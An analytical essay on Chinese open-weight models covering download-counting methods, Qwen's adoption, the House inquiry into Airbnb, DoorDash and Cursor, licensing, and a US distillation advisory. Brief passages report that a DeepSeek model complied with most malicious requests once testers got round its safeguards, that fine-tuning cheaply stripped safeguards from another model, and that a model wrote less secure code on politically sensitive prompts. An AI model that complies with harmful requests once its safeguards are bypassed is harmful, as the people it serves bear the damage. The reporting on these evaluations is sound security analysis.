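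Exporters had to start registering certain transfers at once, although the draft was open for public comment until 15 November. A week after the announcement, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed the process. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) calls this state approval, while *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* (2026), from the Chinese financial news outlet 财联社, calls it registration. MiniMax's registration covers some recent and forthcoming models, for both open release and licensing abroad. One start-up founder told 财联社 that companies had often been cautious because they had to guess what was allowed. Clearer rules could therefore encourage releases, though they also give officials a chance to stop one.

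Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, while the consultation was still open. Chinese companies could evidently still release their best models, but they now had to take account of the rules the government was writing for such releases.

### The decline in data disclosure

While open weights became more common, disclosure of training data became less so. Longpre and colleagues took the 200 most downloaded models in each of 265 weeks, 2,875 models in all, and had trained annotators record what the developers had published about each one. Weighted by downloads, the shares were as follows (in per cent):

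| | Up to 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data disclosed and available | 79.3 | 58.5 | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| Training data not disclosed | 9.8 | 23.4 | 31.6 | 43.1 |

In their text, Longpre and colleagues give the last figure in the first row as 39 per cent. In 2025, for the first time, people downloaded models with undisclosed data more often than models with available data.

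R1 can't have started this decline, since about two-thirds of it (25.8 of 39.5 percentage points) happened before 2025. Companies have had more reason to keep secrets as models have become more valuable. But the fall of nearly 14 points in 2025 was larger than the one in 2024, so R1 and the models that followed it may have contributed.

Part of the decline in disclosure probably reflects a change in what people download. Up to 2022, about three-quarters of downloads were of models that classify text or turn it into numbers for searching, and the best known of these were trained on public collections of text. Later, people downloaded more models that generate text and images. If, for example, 80 per cent of the older kind and 20 per cent of the newer kind came with available training data, a fall in the older kind's share of downloads from 90 to 50 per cent would lower the overall disclosure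 rate from 74 to 50 per cent, even if no developer changed its policy.

DeepSeek published R1's weights and method but not its data, yet R1 received more "likes" on Hugging Face than any model before it. Other developers could reasonably conclude that they could be praised for openness without publishing their data. To show that R1 weakened disclosure, researchers would have to find developers that published their data before January 2025 and stopped afterwards, and they can't identify those developers from download shares.

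## Counting downloads: Alibaba's Qwen

Download counts are also the usual evidence that Chinese models lead among open-weight models. Most of that lead comes from Qwen, a family of models that the e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba has published since 2023. In August 2026 Alibaba announced that Qwen had passed 3 billion downloads. Published estimates of the Chinese share of downloads range from 17 to 45 per cent, mainly because they measure different things.

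### What counts as a download

Lambert and Brand define a Hugging Face download as any HTTP request to the address that serves a model's files. A person who clicks on a link adds one download, and a program that fetches the model every time it starts adds one at each start.

Many requests come from automated tests. A software team may test every change to its code on a fresh machine, which downloads a small model, runs it for a few seconds and deletes it. Forty tests a day on 250 working days add 10,000 downloads a year, even though nobody has put the model to use. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, the serving program, whose tests download OPT-125M, an old 125-million-weight model that hardly anyone uses. The largest case is probably all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a tiny model that turns text into numbers for searching. Software downloaded it 1.55 billion times in seven months of 2026,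 according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's summer report. That is about three-quarters of the downloads of the whole Qwen family in the same period, although only 5,156 people had "liked" the model.

Other kinds of use hardly appear in the count. A cloud company can download a model once, keep a copy and serve it to millions of customers. Downloads from other sites, such as Alibaba's own ModelScope, aren't counted.

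Lambert and Brand reduce the noise partly by tracking only models that generate text, which excludes search models such as all-MiniLM. For the period up to 10 July 2025, they also removed abnormal spikes from each model's daily figures, using a test based on the interquartile range, the span of the middle half of the values. If a model gets between 1,000 and 3,000 downloads on the middle half of days, the range is 2,000, and the usual form of the test with their multiplier of 2.5 rejects any day above 3,000 + 2.5 × 2,000 = 8,000. From August 2025 they added each month's downloads without this filter. Some of the later growth may therefore come from the change of method, and since automated systems mostly fetch small models, the change probably helps Qwen more than its rivals.

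Longpre and colleagues used Hugging Face's internal records to count at most one download per user per day. They dropped models with fewer than 200 total downloads. For most comparisons, they also ignored downloads of models more than a year old, reasoning that automatic requests eventually outnumber real ones. This rule excludes OPT-125M, but also older models that people still choose to use.

### Qwen's lead over Llama

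Lambert and Brand counted 177 million total downloads of American models and 97 million of Chinese models as of March 2025. Chinese models moved ahead in late July. By March 2026 they had 1.15 billion downloads, compared with 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones.

Qwen alone had 942 million downloads, nearly twice as many as Llama, which it had passed the previous September. All other Chinese models together had about 208 million, far fewer than the American total. The Chinese lead in downloads therefore depends on Alibaba. The newer Chinese companies whose large models get much of the attention contributed little to it, and Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* describes their adoption as "actually quite limited".

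Derivatives show the same concentration. Qwen was the base for 1 per cent of new derivatives in January 2024 and 69 per cent in February 2026, when all Chinese models together accounted for 70 per cent. Lambert and Brand counted a derivative only if its page named a base model on their list, it had more than five downloads, and it was not just a conversion into a format for running models locally. Some spam was still counted, notably in June 2024. But people usually have to decide to make and publish a derivative, so these figures are better evidence of developers' preferences than downloads are.

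Lambert and Brand trace the rise to Qwen 2.5, which Alibaba released in September 2024. Hugging Face's summer report credits frequent releases, a wide choice of sizes and the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. A developer can try an idea on a laptop with a small Qwen model and, if it works, move to a larger one.

The number of Qwen derivatives depends on who counts them. In March 2026 Hugging Face (2026) found more than 113,000, or over 200,000 including every model tagged "Qwen". Constellation Research quotes 151,448 from the summer report, 2.6 times Meta's total, with 180 to 210 new ones appearing each day. At that rate the total would have reached about 175,000 by the end of November, which agrees with the "more than 170,000" that 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026) reports from the autumn edition. Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 in August, presumably because it used a looser definition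 or included other websites.

### Why estimates of the Chinese share differ

An invented day on Hugging Face illustrates how much the counting rules matter:

- Nine people download Qwen from Alibaba's page once each, and a test server fetches it 51 times.
- Ten people download a new Meta model three times each.
- Thirty people each download a compressed copy of Qwen that a volunteer group has posted.
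- An old program, running on many machines, fetches an old Google model 880 times.

| Counting rule | Calculation | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|
| Every request, models of any age | 60 ÷ 1,000 | 6% |
| Every request, new models only | 60 ÷ 120 | 50% |
| One download per user, new models only | 10 ÷ 50 | 20% |
| The same, with the compressed copies credited to Alibaba | 40 ÷ 50 | 80% |

The published estimates differ in similar ways. Longpre and colleagues' figure of 17.1 per cent covers models of all kinds created between August 2024 and August 2025 and excludes repeat downloads. They credited each download to the account that posted the files, so unaffiliated users and international online groups received 57.6 per cent of the total, including some downloads of repackaged Chinese models.

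The 44 per cent figure comes from a public dashboard that accompanies the same paper, so people easily confuse the two. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reproduces the dashboard's table for 2025, which gives Chinese models 2.7 billion downloads in their first year, or 44.2 per cent. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025), in *Chinese developers account for over 45% of top open-model public downloads*, also use the dashboard and note that its data include repeat downloads by the same user. On the dashboard, unaffiliated users and online groups have only 21.1 per cent. Praas and colleagues offer a partial explanation for the difference. LM Studio Community packages other developers' models for a desktop program, and a user has to download each package only once, while test servers that fetch a model repeatedly probably go to the original developer's page.

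The 41 per cent figure comes from Hugging Face's spring report, which describes it only as the Chinese share "in the past year". daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* gives the period as February 2025 to February 2026 and the American share as 36.5 per cent. That leaves at most 22.5 per cent for everyone else, close to what the dashboard shows after allowing for other countries, so Hugging Face probably also counted repeat downloads. When the figure circulated again in the summer, 龙's *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* applied it to monthly and total downloads, which the spring report does not do.

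| Source | Chinese share | American share | Models | Period | Repeat downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | 17.1% | 15.8% | All kinds, created during the period | August 2024 to August 2025 | At most one per user per day |
| Hugging Face | 41% | 36.5% | Not stated | February 2025 to February 2026 | Probably included |
| The Decoder | 44.2% | 27.9% | All kinds, in their first year | 2025 | Included |
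| Lambert and Brand | 56% | 35% | About 1,500 language models | November 2023 to March 2026 | Included, without spikes up to July 2025 |

(The shares in the last row follow from Lambert and Brand's totals.)

The four sources' figures differ much less if one compares only China and the United States, and China leads in all of them. Chinese models' share of the two countries' combined downloads is 17.1 ÷ (17.1 + 15.8) = 52 per cent in Longpre and colleagues' data, 53 per cent in Hugging Face's figures, and 61 per cent both on the dashboard and in Lambert and Brand's totals. The lead is narrow in the data that exclude repeat downloads, but those data stop in August 2025, just after Chinese models overtook American ones in Lambert and Brand's count.

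Removing repeat downloads also changes which Chinese company comes first. In Longpre and colleagues' ranking, DeepSeek has 9.6 per cent of downloads and Qwen 4.6 per cent. Crediting repackaged copies to Alibaba would raise Qwen's share, and Qwen has grown a lot since. But much of its enormous lead over DeepSeek in other counts probably comes from machines repeatedly downloading the same small models.

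### Alibaba's 3 billion downloads

Alibaba said in an emailed statement that its models had reached 3 billion downloads "in the past six months" (Rai, 2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*). Hugging Face's summer report, published a day before Rai's story, counted 2.045 billion Qwen downloads for 2026. TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* describes Alibaba's number as about a third larger, but it is 47 per cent larger (3 ÷ 2.045 = 1.47).

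*Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), from the Chinese trade-promotion body CCPIT, instead describes the 3 billion as total downloads since Qwen began, across all platforms, including ModelScope.

CCPIT's version fits the download figures better. Hugging Face's 2.045 billion over about seven months averages 292 million a month, or 1.75 billion in six months. If Alibaba's models had 3 billion downloads in six months, the remaining 1.25 billion must have come from other platforms. For the total since 2023, adding 2.045 billion to the 700 million that the Qwen team reported in January, according to *Alibaba's Qwen leads global open-source AI community with 700 million downloads* (2026), gives 2.75 billion on Hugging Face. Only about 250 million would then have to come from other platforms. The starting figure is uncertain, since KrASIA's *Qwen tops global open-source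 models* put it at over a billion nine days later, but that would still fit a total of "more than 3 billion".

Qwen comes first on any of these readings. In 2026 Hugging Face recorded 418 million downloads for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's.

### Model size and the Relative Adoption Metric

Small models account for most downloads. Among the language models that Lambert and Brand track, those with fewer than 10 billion weights have about 75 per cent. In Hugging Face's count, which includes search models and other tiny ones, models with under 1 billion weights have 83 per cent of all downloads to date and those with over 100 billion have 1 per cent, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese account of the summer report.

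Small models run on cheap hardware, and developers release more of them than large ones. They are also the natural choice for automated tests, which only have to check that the software works. All of this adds to Alibaba's downloads. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, had 32.9 million downloads, compared with 32.8 million for all the models of OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Z.ai together.

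To compare models of different sizes, Lambert and Brand devised the Relative Adoption Metric (RAM):

RAM(*m*, *t*) = *D*(*m*, *t*) ÷ *C*₁₀(*b*, *t*).

*D* is the number of downloads that model *m* received in its first *t* days. *C*₁₀ is the tenth-highest download count at the same age among popular models in *m*'s size class *b*. A score above 1 means the model is ahead of this benchmark. Lambert and Brand chose the tenth-highest count because one extremely popular model can multiply a class's average by ten but barely affects the tenth-highest count.

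Two models with similar downloads can get very different scores. Qwen3.5-4B had 2.4 million downloads after 30 days. The benchmark for models with 1 to 5 billion weights was 500,000, so its score was 2.4 million ÷ 500,000 = 4.8. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had 2.7 million downloads after 30 days, but the benchmark for models with 100 to 250 billion weights was about 206,000, so its score was 13.1. After 180 days, gpt-oss-120b had 21.5 million downloads and a score of 20.3.

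gpt-oss-120b succeeded partly because it had little competition in its class. By late May 2026 it had 37.8 million downloads, and the runner-up, an older Mistral model, had 6.1 million. Its size probably also helped, since 120 billion weights at 4 bits each take up 60 GB, which fits on one data-centre GPU.

Qwen has a clear lead in every size class except models with more than 250 billion weights, where DeepSeek has 47 per cent of downloads. DeepSeek releases a few large models, whereas Alibaba covers nearly every size and gets 44 per cent of downloads of models with fewer than 10 billion weights.

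Early RAM scores can mislead. DeepSeek V3.2 had 648,000 downloads after 90 days and a score of 0.59, and Lambert and Brand cite it as an underperformer. But it had 16 million downloads by 23 May 2026, according to their list of the most downloaded models. It was less than 180 days old then, so more than 15 million must have come in under three months. Either the model became popular late or some automated system began to fetch it. The RAM score doesn't show which happened, because it corrects for a model's size and age but not for who is downloading it.

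### Hosted use and scientific papers

Token counts include hosted use, which download counts miss. Among OpenRouter's ten most used open models each month, Chinese models' share of tokens rose from 2.8 to 72.7 per cent in the 14 months to January 2026. Longpre and colleagues rejected OpenRouter as a measure because it covers a limited range of models and users and its figures favour models that customers can't easily get through an API elsewhere.

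Token counts and downloads both show a shift from American to Chinese models, but they rank developers differently. DeepSeek and Xiaomi, not Alibaba, had the largest shares of open-model tokens in January 2026. In mid-2026, as 龙 reported, the six most used models on the platform came from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai. Lambert and Brand argue that all the available data on use correlate strongly with downloads and have a similar distribution, but this hardly holds for the ranking of developers. A model for agents can process trillions of tokens on copies that a few hosts downloaded once, while a small Qwen model can be downloaded millions of times by programs that each use it briefly.

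Scientific papers provide a measure of use that robots can't inflate as easily as downloads. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million full-text articles for the names of language models. Many of these names have other meanings ("Solar" usually refers to the sun), so Dunivin trained a classifier to check that each passage was about the model. He trained a second to check that the researchers had used the model rather than just mentioned it. He also removed researchers' statements that AI had helped them write. This left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026. The classifier for use was right about 89 per cent of the time, so the results are approximate.

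Dunivin separated papers that use one family of models, usually as a tool, from papers that use several, usually to compare them. The shares for the first half of 2026 were as follows:

| Family | Papers using one family | Papers using several |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 44.2% | 64.6% |
| Qwen | 22.0% | 62.1% |
| Llama | 8.6% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek | 3.0% | 26.2% |

Qwen is well ahead of every other open family here, as it is in downloads, and DeepSeek is far behind. That makes sense, because researchers often want a model they can run and modify on university machines. But GPT is still the most common choice, which download counts can't show because most GPT models are closed.

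Qwen is also much more popular among researchers connected with China. After adjusting for field and date, Dunivin estimates that 37.1 per cent of single-family papers with a Chinese institution used a Chinese open model in 2026. Among papers with no visible link to China, an estimated 9.2 per cent used a Chinese open model and about twice as many, 18.5 per cent, used an open model from elsewhere.

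### Dependence and influence

The download totals don't show where users are. Hugging Face notes that people tend to use models most in the region that produced them. Some of Qwen's 2 billion downloads in 2026 must therefore have come from China, and those downloads don't measure how much people elsewhere rely on Alibaba.

Derivatives are better evidence of reliance than downloads, but each counts as one, however much its maker relies on the original model. According to 华尔街见闻, most American open models with over 100 billion weights released in the first seven months of 2026 were built on Chinese ones. These include models that American companies had merely compressed, converted to another format or adapted to a particular chip, as AMD did with Kimi K2. If Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, stopped publishing models, AMD could do the same with another company's. A company that had fine-tuned Qwen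 on its own records, rebuilt its software around the result and tested it for a year would find it harder to switch.

People also stay engaged with an open model for only about six weeks on average, according to the spring report, which suggests that switching is often easy. Users may still come to depend on Alibaba if they always switch to the next Qwen. The company would then have some power over them through the terms of future models. TNW reports that Alibaba wants to charge the heaviest users of its open models.

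Alibaba's influence is easiest to see in research papers. A model comparison published in 2026 is about as likely to include Qwen as GPT, so Alibaba's decisions about training data and model sizes affect what researchers can discover and which results they can reproduce. Downloads helped make Qwen common in research, since tools tend to support popular models, which makes them convenient to study.

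Download counts don't measure Qwen's political influence. The Decoder cites a finding by NewsGuard, an American media-rating company, that many Chinese models repeated or failed to correct pro-Chinese falsehoods 60 per cent of the time. The Decoder concludes that propaganda will spread into whatever people build on such models. That worry is reasonable for a chatbot that answers questions on Taiwan, but much less so for a model that sorts invoices or checks whether a program starts. To estimate the effect, researchers would need to know how many people read Qwen's answers on political subjects and whether the answers changed their minds.

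## Building products on Chinese models: the House investigation

On 29 April 2026, the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party opened a joint inquiry into how companies use Chinese models, which download counts can't show. They first wrote to Airbnb, the home-rental company, and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, then to the food-delivery company DoorDash on 31 July. On 20 November the committees' Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a 50-page report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*. They warned that American businesses were coming to depend on Chinese models, as rural phone companies once depended on Huawei's equipment.

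All three companies supplied documents and briefed committee staff, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The chairmen called the companies "illustrative, not exhaustive" examples. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), which covers roughly the first 20 pages, found no accusation there that any of the companies broke the law.

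### What the companies used

Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another summarises about 250,000 customer-support cases and calls a day. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, told Bloomberg in October 2025 that the company relied on Qwen because it was "fast and cheap".

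DoorDash uses Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 to review computer code, sending the easier work to Kimi and the harder work to Anthropic's Fable 5 (ComplexDiscovery, *DoorDash AI inquiry turns model selection into a governance test*, 2026). On DoorDash's own benchmark, this pair did better than the two Anthropic models it replaced, and it cost less. DoorDash also told the committees that it had put 25 families of Chinese models to "non-trivial" use, meaning that it had spent at least $5,000 running each one. The 25 families could therefore have cost as little as $125,000 in total, so the number is better evidence of wide experimentation than of heavy reliance.

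Anysphere released Composer 2 on 19 March 2026 as its own model. It said it had continued training a base model and added reinforcement learning, but it didn't name the base. Within hours, an independent developer examined Cursor's traffic and found an internal label that pointed to Kimi K2.5. Anysphere then confirmed that Kimi K2.5 was the base, and one of its founders called the omission "a miss". Cursor had more than a million daily users and 50,000 business customers, according to the committees' letter to Anysphere.

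The chairmen concluded that price, customisation and near-leading performance were driving the choice to build on Chinese models. In the most recent independent ranking they consulted, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

### What the committees could trace

The committees' letters cite public sources for all three cases: Chesky's interview, a post on X by a DoorDash founder, and press coverage of the label in Cursor's traffic. The committees would probably not have noticed a company that used Qwen internally and said nothing publicly about it.

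Airbnb and DoorDash both said they had never paid a Chinese model developer and had no commercial agreement with one, so their use would not have shown up in spending figures either. Download counts are hardly more informative. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests models, reported that Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many downloads in its first month as DeepSeek-R1, and less than a twentieth as many as OpenAI's gpt-oss. A few months later, a sister model was the basis of a product with a million daily users, so CAISI's figures were a poor guide to the Kimi family's importance.

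The chairmen's wider estimates are weak. The chairmen repeated a figure of 41 per cent of downloads, which matches Hugging Face's and has the same problems. In April they also wrote that Chinese models had reportedly grown from 1 to 30 per cent of "global AI workloads" during 2025. They took this from an article on the blogging site Medium and didn't define "workloads" in their letters. Menlo Ventures found that open models from all countries had 11 per cent of the enterprise market in late 2025, so 30 per cent can't describe ordinary business use.

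The committees also searched Chinese military procurement records. They found a July tender for DeepSeek in a People's Liberation Army cyber training facility, and another project that required models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet. Major American companies use some of the same model families. Such overlap is expected with a nonrival good, and it is weak evidence about the risk to those companies, since the army's copy of DeepSeek has no effect on an American company's copy.

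### Data sent to a developer

The April letters combined several dangers into one warning. Airbnb, according to the chairmen, was "importing an architecture designed to serve the Chinese state". It is easier to judge the dangers separately, because they arise in different circumstances and have different remedies:

| Risk | When it arises | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure of data | A company sends text to a service it doesn't control | Running the weights on its own or trusted servers |
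| Built-in behaviour | Any copy of the weights, wherever it runs | Tests, fine-tuning, limits on what the product may do |
| Commercial dependence | A company needs the developer's next version, or can't easily switch | Permissive licences, good alternatives, software that works with several models |

A company that uses Alibaba's or Moonshot AI's own service sends its customers' text to that developer. The letter to Airbnb cites China's 2017 National Intelligence Law, which requires companies to assist state intelligence work, and argues that many harmless fragments of text can reveal something sensitive when combined. This is a serious objection to using these services, but Airbnb doesn't use them. The committees accepted in November that a company is much less likely to send user data directly to China if it runs the models on American servers.

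A weight file can't transmit anything by itself, but the programs around it can. ComplexDiscovery mentions telemetry, borrowed software components and careless configuration as ways for data to leave a company's own servers. If the model can operate other software, for example as a coding agent with access to the company's files and the internet, its behaviour also partly determines where the data go, even when the company owns the machines.

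Cursor's business customers were in a weaker position than Airbnb. They sent their code to Anysphere, which chose the model and the host, and at first they didn't know whose model was processing it.

### Behaviour built into the weights

Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and changes them to reduce the average error on a set of *N* examples:

*L*(*θ*) = (1/*N*) × [*ℓ*₁(*θ*) + *ℓ*₂(*θ*) + … + *ℓ*_N(*θ*)].

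Here *θ* stands for all the weights, and *ℓ*ᵢ is the model's error on example *i*. For each example, the training software calculates which direction of change in the weights would improve the model's answer, then moves the weights in the average direction. Airbnb support calls presumably include few questions about the status of Taiwan, so they provide almost no direct training towards a different answer on that subject. The answer may still drift, because the same weights are used for every subject, but by default the derivative model keeps most of what its base model learnt. Compression changes the model even less. Distillation also passes on traits, because the new model learns to imitate the old one's answers, including any evasions.

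In its late 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI measured how far several models' answers agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points. It asked the models a set of questions in English, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic, scored each answer by the percentage of that question's talking points it agreed with, and averaged the scores. Kimi scored about 26 per cent in Chinese and 7 per cent in English, and had very low scores in Spanish and Arabic. Its Chinese score was close to that of DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested.

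An American company that tested Kimi only in English would therefore see about a quarter of the effect that its Chinese-speaking customers might encounter. The score measures only agreement, so a model that declines to discuss a subject may score low even though most people would call its refusal censorship. The scores also can't be compared with those from CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, because CAISI had added questions since then. The chairmen cited that earlier evaluation as evidence that leading Chinese models repeated party-approved narratives far more often than American ones.

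How much this matters depends on the product. Taiwan will seldom come up when a model summarises complaints about broken heating. But travellers use Airbnb's assistant, and if one exchange in 10,000 touched on such a subject, that would be eight exchanges a day.

The evidence about computer code is more worrying for a company like Anysphere. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's model was significantly more likely to write insecure code when the request contained terms that are politically sensitive in China but irrelevant to the programming. The chairmen attribute this to ideological training that damages technical performance as a side effect. They then told Airbnb that Qwen "introduces identical structural vulnerabilities", but they inferred this from the fact that the same Chinese rules apply to Alibaba, not from a test. In CAISI's comparison, Qwen3-Next-80B was evidently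 less censored than DeepSeek's R1-0528, so the same rules do not produce the same behaviour in every model.

The letter to Airbnb also cites CAISI's finding that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. That finding concerns safeguards, not politics, and CAISI didn't test any Moonshot model in that evaluation.

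Fine-tuning can deliberately remove a trait from a model. In February 2025, the American search company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had trained to answer political questions the original avoided. In the House report, the chairmen warn that testers removed most of the safeguards from a recent Chinese model for an estimated $4,400. If training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests is that cheap, training it to stop avoiding Tiananmen Square probably is too. A company could check by asking Qwen and its own customised version questions like CAISI's and comparing the scores. It is much harder to remove a fault that nobody has noticed, such as a tendency to write worse code when the prompt contains an irrelevant word.

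### Licences and dependence

If a developer stops publishing its models, people who run their own copy of one lose only the next version, as Llama's users found. The developer can also publish that version but charge for its use.

The most permissive licences leave the developer little to bargain with. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the same MIT licence as DeepSeek-R1, according to the newsletter Memorandum. That licence has no expiry date and no clause that lets the developer withdraw it. Alibaba has published many Qwen models under Apache 2.0, whose terms make the copyright grant perpetual and irrevocable. Alibaba or DeepSeek can attach different terms to a new model, but people who hold the old one keep their permission to use it and can pass copies on.

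The terms for the largest models have become stricter:

| Model | Licence | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, GLM-5.2 | MIT | Free for anyone who keeps the copyright notice |
| Qwen 3.8-Max, 27 billion weights | Standard open-source | Free |
| Qwen 3.8-Max, 2.4 trillion weights | Custom | Restricted |
| Kimi K3 | Custom | Free for most; large companies that sell access to models need an agreement |

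Kimi K3's terms would affect the three companies differently. Airbnb and DoorDash use models in their own operations, so the clause on selling access probably wouldn't apply to them. Anysphere sells a product whose main component is a model, and it has 50,000 business customers, so its twelve-month revenue almost certainly exceeds the $20 million limit. If it built a successor to Composer 2 on K3, it would probably have to negotiate with Moonshot AI first. K3 would then be a club good for Anysphere, as it already is for large cloud companies, although the weights would be no scarcer.

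The developer's bargaining power is limited by what the customer could do instead. Let *u*₁ be the new version's value to a company over a year and *u*₀ the value of the old version, which it already has for free. Let *a* be the value of the best rival model after paying for it, and *s* the cost of switching to that rival. The most the company would pay for the new version is

*u*₁ − max(*u*₀, *a* − *s*).

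Suppose the new version is worth $3 million, the old one $2.2 million and the rival $2.6 million, and that switching to the rival costs $750,000. The rival is worth $1.85 million in the first year, less than the old version, so the developer can charge at most $800,000 for the new one. If the developer could withdraw the old version, as the owner of a closed model can, it could charge up to $1.15 million. If switching cost nothing, the developer could charge only $400,000. Old versions published under permissive terms protect their users, though less each year as better models appear and *u*₀ falls behind.

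DoorDash gave the committees a rough idea of *s*. The company said that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most of its other uses to different models almost immediately.

The chairmen believe that the dependence is deliberate. They quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who described the approach as combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", and they argue that state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing power let Chinese developers sell at a loss until customers are committed. The new licences fit this account, but they also fit a simpler one, in which start-ups with large bills are trying to collect some money from companies that resell their work. Stanford HAI considers it uncertain whether the developers' commercial strategies are viable in the long term,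 which would give the developers reason to charge under either account.

Governments can also interrupt the supply. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now at OpenAI, as surprised that Beijing still allowed the release of a model as capable as K3. Washington may be the more immediate threat to American users. The committees' letter to DoorDash mentions possible sanctions on Chinese developers and the Department of War's decision in June to list Alibaba, an investor in Moonshot AI, as a Chinese military company. That listing doesn't stop private companies from using the models. A broader ban could make it illegal to use a copy that still worked and that its developer had permanently given away.

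### The comparison with Huawei and DJI

In their foreword to the report, which the House Homeland Security Committee published, the chairmen compare Chinese AI to earlier Chinese network equipment and drones. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE threatened American networks. Small and rural phone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. Police forces, farmers and power companies likewise adopted drones from the Chinese company DJI before the federal government restricted new foreign-made drone models in December 2025. The chairmen think AI could be worse because a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

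CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, similarly argues that widespread use of Chinese AI gives the party leverage and carries its ideology and security flaws into foreign systems "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". That is plausible for ideology and flaws, which stay in every copy, but leverage requires someone in Beijing to be able to withhold something that users need.

Thirty-two companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, gave the opposing arguments in a joint statement on 24 July (Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026)). They argued that organisations can examine open weights, run them on their own machines and avoid relying on a single provider. Many signatories sell chips, cloud services or software that benefit from free models. Their statement defended open weights in general, but its arguments,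 which vary in strength, also apply to Chinese weights.

Hosting at home is the best of them. It deals with most of the data risk, and the committees conceded as much.

Replacing a model is also much easier than replacing Huawei equipment, which had to be physically removed from cell towers. DoorDash's code reviewer already divides its work between a Chinese and an American model. Replacement is harder when a company has built a product closely around one model, or when buyers don't know which model a product uses. A Cursor customer who wanted to avoid Chinese models in March 2026 couldn't have known that the product used one until an outsider inspected its traffic. The chairmen's proposals therefore include an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models in a product. The joint statement conceded that modified versions are hard to trace.

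Inspection is the weakest of the three, because nobody can tell what a model will do by reading its weights. In practice, inspecting a model means testing it, and tests find only what they happen to provoke. Suppose a fault appears only when a request contains some unusual term, and one ordinary request in 10,000 contains it. A company that tries 1,000 ordinary requests will miss the term altogether with probability

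(1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90.

It would need about 30,000 requests for a 95 per cent chance of encountering the term at least once, and it would still have to recognise the bad answer. Outsiders can at least run such tests on open weights for as long as they like without the developer knowing, whereas the developer of a closed model can watch the tests and change the model afterwards.

Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies expects companies to "ignore security and safety issues" for the sake of a lower initial cost (quoted in Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). By the summer the committees were more sympathetic to the companies. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026) describes "productive discussions" with Airbnb and Anysphere, and adds a question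 about whether the United States offers a good enough alternative.

### The September advisory and the Chinese response

The chairmen's case against the developers, as opposed to the models, rests partly on a September 2026 advisory from three American security agencies. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of training their models on billions of tokens taken from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew. They say the companies got around regional restrictions through a grey market of intermediaries called "transfer stations", and bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share. They call distillation the core of these companies' strategy.

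The models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3 include GPT-5, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025. It may have contributed to a later version of V3, but not to the R1 that DeepSeek published in January 2025. The models that Moonshot AI supposedly distilled include gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run without a false account. These oddities don't disprove the main charge, but they make it harder to tell how much distillation contributed to any particular model.

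The agencies advise American developers to look for suspicious accounts, subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, and share what they learn. Their advice is not a warning that the weights of distilled models are dangerous to run. The chairmen made the same distinction in their letter to DoorDash, writing that unauthorised distillation would not by itself show that a model contained malicious code or compromised weights. They treat such distillation as evidence about the supplier's character.

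Moonshot AI denied distilling Fable to build K3, according to Chinese media reports that ComplexDiscovery cites via NPR. Randy Xian, a Moonshot AI employee, argued that the charge was implausible because K3 came out only about two weeks after Fable 5 became available. Two weeks is too short to train a model of that size from scratch, but it could be long enough to collect Fable 5's answers for the last stages of training. The timing therefore limits what Moonshot AI could have taken but doesn't rule out distillation.

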